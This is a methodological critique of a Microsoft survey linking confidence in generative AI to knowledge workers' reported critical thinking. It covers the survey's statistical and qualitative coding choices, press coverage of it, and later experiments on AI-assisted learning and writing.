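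The models also treat five-point ratings as evenly spaced. Moving from 1 to 2 on confidence in AI must change the log-odds by the same amount as moving from 4 to 5, although the step from "very" to "extremely" confident may mean little to some people. The effort ratings have the same problem, and many of them are also at the bottom of the scale. For comprehension, 333 of 849 ratings were "much less effort", and participants who chose it could not report a larger reduction. Models designed for ordered categories would avoid the assumption of even spacing in the effort ratings.

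Finally, confidence may not match skill. Tankelevitch and colleagues note that a person's confidence may be too high or too low overall, or may be no higher for tasks they do well than for tasks they do badly. The survey didn't test anyone's ability, so a participant who rated their confidence in evaluation at 5 could be an expert or could be bad at noticing errors. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. It matters for their suggestion that building up workers' expertise "and associated self-confidence" may improve critical thinking, because a course that raised only confidence might not help.

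Lee et al. also state that their analysis "does not establish causation". But in the same part of the paper they write that task confidence "significantly influences how users engage with AI tools", which is a causal claim. It would have been accurate to write that confidence "is related to" how users engage with the tools.

### What the press and the authors said

In the subheading of *Microsoft Study Finds AI Makes Human Cognition "Atrophied and Unprepared"*, 404 Media says that people think less critically the more they use AI at work. The survey couldn't have found this, because all participants used GenAI at least once a week, the questionnaire didn't ask how much they used it, and amount of use wasn't a predictor in any model. Confidence in AI can't stand in for amount of use, since somebody who uses ChatGPT fifty times a day and doubts every answer would count as having low confidence.

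The phrase "atrophied and unprepared" comes from the paper's introduction, not from the survey's data. It appears in a summary of *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 work by Lisanne Bainbridge, who argued that when machines do the routine work and people handle only the exceptions, people lose the practice they need for those exceptions. 404 Media quotes the passage as the researchers' own and doesn't mention Bainbridge. The survey questioned each person only once, so it couldn't have measured a decline in ability.

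In the Fortune article *AI might already be warping our brains*, Berger (2025) correctly reports the relationships with confidence and says that the "atrophied" passage draws on past findings, but the headline presents that passage as the new study's warning. Berger also lists less varied output among the study's findings, although it came from earlier research that had motivated the survey.

Lev Tankelevitch, who co-wrote the survey, told Fortune that AI works best as a "thought partner", and that the survey suggests people who see a task as low-stakes "may not review outputs as critically". The finding about low-stakes tasks comes from the written answers, since the statistical models didn't include a measure of stakes.

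Another author, Advait Sarkar, described the survey in a September 2025 talk. In the annotated transcript, *Artificial Intelligence as a Tool for Thought* (Sarkar, 2025), he says that workers "reported" putting less effort into critical thinking with AI, and that the effect was greater when they had more confidence in AI and less in themselves. The claim about confidence in AI fits five of the six effort models, but the claim about self-confidence fits only two. A few lines later, he sums up this and other research without the word "reported", saying of our ideas that "we think about them less critically". A footnote does credit Bainbridge for the argument about losing practice.

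### A later study with students

Akgun and Toker (2026), in *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?*, used Lee's three confidence questions, lightly reworded for academic work, in a survey of 891 college students, 645 in the United States and 246 in Türkiye. They also asked a similar yes-or-no question about critical thinking, and removed 26 people who answered "yes" without evidence of any specific tactic. The same check would be useful in a repeat of Lee's survey.

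The students rated their general tendency instead of describing a particular task. Their three ratings tended to rise and fall together, so Akgun and Toker combined them into a single score. This score had a correlation of only 0.08 with reporting critical thinking, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. In a larger model that included students' familiarity with GenAI and how they worked with it, confidence had no significant direct relationship with critical thinking (0.056, p = 0.336). It had a very small indirect relationship (0.029), because more confident students tended to be more familiar with GenAI, and more familiar students tended to do more dividing up of work with the tool and reworking of its output. The direct relationship didn't differ significantly between the two countries.

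This neither confirms nor contradicts the original pattern, because a combined score can't show opposite relationships. If the coefficients from Lee and colleagues applied to these students, raising all three ratings by one point would change the log-odds of a "yes" by 0.26 − 0.69 + 0.31, or −0.12. We would therefore expect a weak overall relationship even if each kind of confidence mattered a lot.

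The evidence for combining the ratings was also fairly weak. Their internal consistency was 0.615, below the conventional minimum of 0.70, and confidence in evaluation shared only about a fifth of its variation with the common factor. Akgun and Toker suggest that the ratings converged because students weren't judging a specific task, which is a good reason to ask about each example separately, as the original survey did. They could still test the pattern by entering the three ratings in their model as separate predictors.

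## The written answers and how far the self-reports can be trusted

The statistical models link confidence in AI to critical thinking, but they don't include people's reasons. Lee and colleagues looked for those in the written answers, where participants explained why they had or hadn't thought critically and why an activity had taken more or less effort.

### From answers to themes

The researchers used open coding, which means they created labels ("codes") as they read the answers instead of starting from a fixed list. One researcher coded the responses of 50 participants in discussion with three others, and together they built a codebook, the list of codes. Another researcher then joined and trained on the codebook, and the two coded the remaining 269 responses. The final codebook has 31 codes: eight for ways of thinking critically, three for motives, seven for barriers and 13 for reasons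 why effort rose or fell.

When the coders disagreed, they talked until they agreed, a method called "negotiated agreement" that suits ambiguous material. Participant P275, for example, had ChatGPT make a passage sound professional, and wrote that the task was simple, that ChatGPT could obviously do it and that critical thinking "didn't feel relevant". That answer could count as trust in AI or as a trivial task, and Lee and colleagues quote it under trust. Coders who discuss such choices have to give reasons for them, which helps them treat the next similar answer the same way.

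But Lee and colleagues don't report how often the coders agreed before they talked, so readers can't tell whether two other researchers with the same codebook would get similar counts, or which of the 31 codes are unreliable. Negotiation can also hide a problem if a newcomer tends to defer to the person who wrote the codebook. It is also unclear whether both coders read all 269 responses. If they divided them up, many disagreements would have gone unnoticed.

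The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa's correction for chance agreement matters most for rare themes. Suppose two coders each apply "lack of time" to 44 of the 319 participants, picked at random. They will agree on about 76% of participants, mostly because both usually leave the code off. If two coders who apply the code that often agree on 90% of participants, kappa is only (0.90 − 0.76) / (1 − 0.76), or 0.58.

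Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), whose paper shares one author with the survey, did report kappa in a later experiment on AI-assisted writing. Two of them separately coded 40 of 214 written answers and reached a kappa of 0.85 for one code and 0.63 for another, so readers know to be more careful with the second code. A similar check on the survey would have taken little extra work.

### What the counts mean

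The most common motive for critical thinking was avoiding bad outcomes, which 116 of the 319 participants mentioned. Improving the quality of the work was mentioned by 74, and developing skills by 13. The next table lists the barriers to critical thinking. Participants who had answered "no" to the question about critical thinking ticked reasons from a list just before writing their explanations, so the table also shows the option on that list closest to each barrier.

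| Barrier | Participants | Nearest tick-box option |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in and reliance on GenAI | 83 | None |
| Difficulty improving the response | 72 | Not sure how to improve AI suggestions |
| Difficulty inspecting the response | 58 | Not sure how to verify information |
| Task seems trivial | 55 | Task doesn't require critical thinking |
| Lack of time | 44 | Not enough time |
| GenAI plays only a secondary role | 14 | Task doesn't require critical thinking |
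| Not part of the job | 11 | Not prioritised by management |

These numbers count the people whose answers raised a theme and don't estimate how common it is. Of the 319 participants, 83 (26%) mentioned trust and reliance, but this doesn't mean that trust stops a quarter of knowledge workers from thinking critically. Someone who trusted ChatGPT completely but wrote about being busy isn't among the 83. The total also includes any participants who answered "yes" for all three examples and so never had to explain a "no".

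The tick-boxes probably shaped the answers too. Six of the seven barriers resemble an option that people had just read. The exception, trust in GenAI, is also the most common barrier, which makes it the most convincing. But participants had rated their confidence in AI at the end of their first example, so the idea wasn't new to them by the second example.

The list of tactics shown to people who answered "yes" may have had a similar effect. It includes looking things up on trusted websites or in textbooks. This may partly explain why 114 people described checking GenAI's output against outside sources or their own knowledge, while only 23 described checking the sources that GenAI cited. The list had less influence on other codes, such as adjusting the style of a text to suit the task (45 people).

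### One answer, from quotation to barrier

P295, a sales development representative, wrote, "I must reach a certain quota daily or risk losing my job", and said that GenAI saved time and that there wasn't much room "to ponder over the result". The coders coded this answer as "lack of time". They grouped that code with "not part of the job" as motivation barriers, or reasons people might not make critical thinking a priority. P295 counts once among the 44 people in the table, whether time pressure came up in one example or in all three.

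Coding a written answer loses much of what it says. One participant skipped checking the AI's output because they had little time and feared losing their job if they missed a quota. The quota seems to matter as much as the lack of time, and another coder might have created a code for incentives. P267, who used ChatGPT for a pharmacist's professional development record, also feared for her job, but she double-checked the text because she might otherwise face suspension.

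The models couldn't have shown this, because they don't include time pressure or what was at stake. The written answers are useful here for deciding what a follow-up study should measure.

The written answers also add detail to the findings on confidence. Some participants trusted ChatGPT because it had done well before. Others doubted their own ability to check grammar or write a legal letter, so they accepted its output by default. The codebook groups both reasons under trust and reliance, although the statistical models separate participants' confidence in AI from their confidence in themselves.

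The written answers aren't independent evidence for the statistical models' results, since the same people supplied both kinds of data in one sitting, and people can invent a sensible reason for a habit afterwards. Lee and colleagues could have checked whether participants who wrote about trusting GenAI also gave it higher confidence ratings for that task, but they don't report doing so.

### Three shifts in effort

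Lee and colleagues conclude from the explanations of the effort ratings that GenAI moves effort from one kind of work to another. The numbers in brackets refer to participants.

| Activities | Reported shift | Reasons for less effort | Reasons for more effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, comprehension | From gathering information to verifying it | Finding information (111), organising it (87) | Checking for errors (56) |
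| Application | From solving problems to integrating responses | Tailored solutions (77), applying the user's examples to new cases (9) | Adapting responses to the task (19) |
| Analysis, synthesis, evaluation | From doing the task to overseeing it | Automated creation (129), structure for complex tasks (48), feedback (40), few mistakes (19) | Steering GenAI (48), putting needs into a prompt (45), evaluating output (42) |

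The researchers call overseeing the AI "task stewardship", because the user guides the tool but remains accountable for the result. P24 described doing this work when making pictures, which meant deciding what to draw, working out how to phrase it for the AI, and then correcting "wacky outputs". P36 said that fitting generated code into existing code "was more effort than just doing it myself in the end".

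The questionnaire had separate questions about the reasons for "more" and "less" effort, so the answers may come from different people doing different tasks. The word "shift", however, suggests that the same people spend less effort on one thing and more on another. The evidence for extra work in integrating responses comes from only 19 participants.

The researchers also had to decide which activity each explanation belonged to. They discuss a lawyer's checking of legal sources under knowledge, although the questionnaire had a separate rating for "evaluating and quality checking". Participants gave only 29 ratings of "more" or "much more" effort for knowledge and 42 for comprehension, so some of the 56 people who wrote about verifying information were probably explaining why they rated evaluation as taking more effort. The answers show that people see checking, adapting and steering as work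 that GenAI creates, but not that this work cancels out the savings, and most of the effort ratings suggest that it doesn't.

### Questions without published results

Lee and colleagues give no tallies for five of the closed questions. These covered the tactics people used, how they had learned to think critically with GenAI, their reasons for not doing so, their reasons for using GenAI and whether they wanted it to automate the task entirely.

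The biggest loss is the missing tally of reasons for not thinking critically. The options included "The task doesn't require critical thinking" and "Not enough time in my schedule". If most of the 381 "no" answers came with the first reason, people were mainly saving their effort for tasks that needed it, but if most came with the second, they were skipping checks they thought worthwhile. A tally would also be a better guide than the written answers to how common each reason was in these examples, because everyone who answered "no" saw the same options.

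### Four readings of "less effort"

Suppose an analyst has ChatGPT summarise three market reports and then rates analysis as "less effort". In her case, the four possible meanings that Lee and colleagues consider would look like this:

1. **The same thinking with support.** She still weighs the reports against each other, and the summaries make this easier.
2. **Thinking handed to the AI.** ChatGPT compares the reports, and she adopts its conclusion.
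3. **Less thinking.** She passes on the summaries without comparing the reports.
4. **Confusion about the question.** She compares the reports as carefully as ever but saves an hour of typing, and her rating reflects the typing.

Lee and colleagues saw the confusion in some answers, often from people who were satisfied with GenAI's response, but they don't say how many answers showed it. They suggest that people rarely think about critical thinking in their daily work and so may report it inaccurately.

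The survey's existing data could narrow down the other three readings of "less effort". That rating is hard to explain as the same thinking done with support when the person reported no critical thinking, but that reading becomes more likely when they reported some. The paper doesn't break down the effort ratings by whether people reported critical thinking.

Many participants must also have imagined doing the task without GenAI, rather than remembered it. Chat histories could only help them recall the task they did with GenAI. The teacher who generated a picture about hand washing might have compared this with drawing one, searching for a photograph or using no picture, and each comparison could produce a different rating. Several participants compared ChatGPT with searching on Google, so "without GenAI" often meant with another tool.

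Lee and colleagues propose several remedies:

- In think-aloud studies, people say what they are thinking as they work. This could separate support from handing over the thinking, although having to talk may itself make people more careful.
- Task-based tests would measure performance directly.
- Usage data from the tools could show what people do with them, but not what they think while reading.
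- Asking people brief questions during the working day would reduce the reliance on memory.
- Following the same people over time could show whether their habits change.

In *Understanding, Protecting, and Augmenting Human Cognition with Generative AI*, Tankelevitch, Kittur and colleagues (2025) also call for tests of what causes changes in critical thinking and for research on prolonged use. Two of the survey's authors contributed to that paper, which summarizes a workshop at the conference where the survey appeared.

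### What three experiments measured instead

Three later experiments gave people tasks instead of asking them about past work. Each measured something the survey couldn't, though none repeated the survey.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) of the AI company Anthropic tested whether people understand work that AI has helped them do. They randomly gave half of 52 programmers a chat assistant that could write all the code they needed. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks with Trio, a programming library they had never used, and then took a 14-question quiz without AI.

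According to Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz, against 67% for the others. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Screen recordings showed how participants used the assistant. Four left all the coding to it and averaged 39%. Two others also had it write code but then asked questions to understand the result, and averaged 86%. These groups are tiny and participants chose their own approach, so the questions may not have caused the higher scores. But the comparison supports the view in Lee's survey that finished work is a poor guide to thinking, since both groups used AI-written code.

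Participants in such an experiment may also use AI when told not to. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the people told not to use AI did so anyway. Stricter warnings only reduced this to about 25%, so the researchers changed recruitment platforms and checked screen recordings.

Asirvatham, Betti and colleagues (2026), in *Training novices to think, or giving them LLMs?*, examined the quality of people's work and the reasoning visible in it. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI and Bocconi University, studied 1,053 first-year Bocconi students. They randomly assigned 13 whole classes to receive ChatGPT, short training in causal reasoning, both or neither. The students then wrote up to 180 words of advice on getting more alumni to notice and use the university's merchandise shop, and three raters scored each text from 1 to 5.

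ChatGPT raised the score by 0.86 points from 2.09. The training didn't raise the score, but trained students more often explained why an idea would work (by about 0.55 standard deviations) and when it might fail (by about 0.85). Their ideas were also more varied. ChatGPT on its own didn't improve either kind of explanation. It also didn't make students' ideas measurably more alike, which is the effect, called "mechanised convergence", that helped to motivate the survey.

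Trained students kept these gains when they also had ChatGPT. Asirvatham and colleagues take this as a sign that the students were still using the skill themselves, which is possible. But the researchers had asked them to apply the training, and a student could have done that by telling ChatGPT to include reasons and exceptions. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell whether students learned anything from working with ChatGPT. With only 13 classes, differences between classes could also have affected the results more than the number of students suggests.

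OpenAI's *Better answers, broader thinking* (2026) describes causal reasoning as a form of critical thinking. People in the survey mainly described a different form, checking GenAI's output. The trial didn't test whether students noticed mistakes in ChatGPT's advice.

Ghosh and colleagues did test whether people notice mistakes. They gave 214 people on Prolific five writing tasks, each with a plan and draft that AI had written in advance, and planted an error in each of three plans. Before giving their final verdict, some participants had to identify an assumption behind the plan, some had to consider what would happen if a step failed, some did both and some did neither.

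People who looked for assumptions accepted faulty work least often, and those who considered a failed step accepted it most often. Only the difference between these two groups was significant. The researchers call the assumptions prompt the most effective at reducing overreliance, but that is too strong, because people given this prompt didn't differ significantly from people given no prompt.

The researchers' further analysis of accuracy, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, reverses both the order of the four groups and the difference between faulty and faultless drafts. They may have coded accuracy backwards in this model, but they don't discuss the reversal.

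### Did people's own reports match their performance?

In Shen and Tamkin's trial, the AI group rated the programming task as easier than the other group did. This agrees with the survey's finding that GenAI usually reduces perceived effort, and it comes from comparing two groups instead of from participants' memories. The AI group also reported learning less, which matched their lower scores. But they gave these ratings after the quiz, which may have shown them how little they had learned, and Lee's participants took no such quiz.

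Ghosh and colleagues found that people who answered both kinds of prompt rated them as more helpful than people who answered only one kind did, but weren't significantly better at rejecting faulty work. The four groups also gave similar ratings of their own critical thinking. This limited evidence suggests that people are better at judging whether a task was easy than whether they thought well about it. If so, the effort ratings in Lee's survey are more reliable as reports of ease than as reports of critical thinking.

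None of the experiments tested the survey's main statistical finding, that people report less critical thinking when they have more confidence in AI. Shen and Tamkin cite the survey as evidence that people have lower confidence when they use GenAI, but the survey made no comparison that could show such a drop. The writing experiment collected the data needed for a better test of the main finding. Participants rated their confidence in each AI plan and draft, and the researchers knew which ones contained errors. They could therefore check whether the most confident people missed the most errors.
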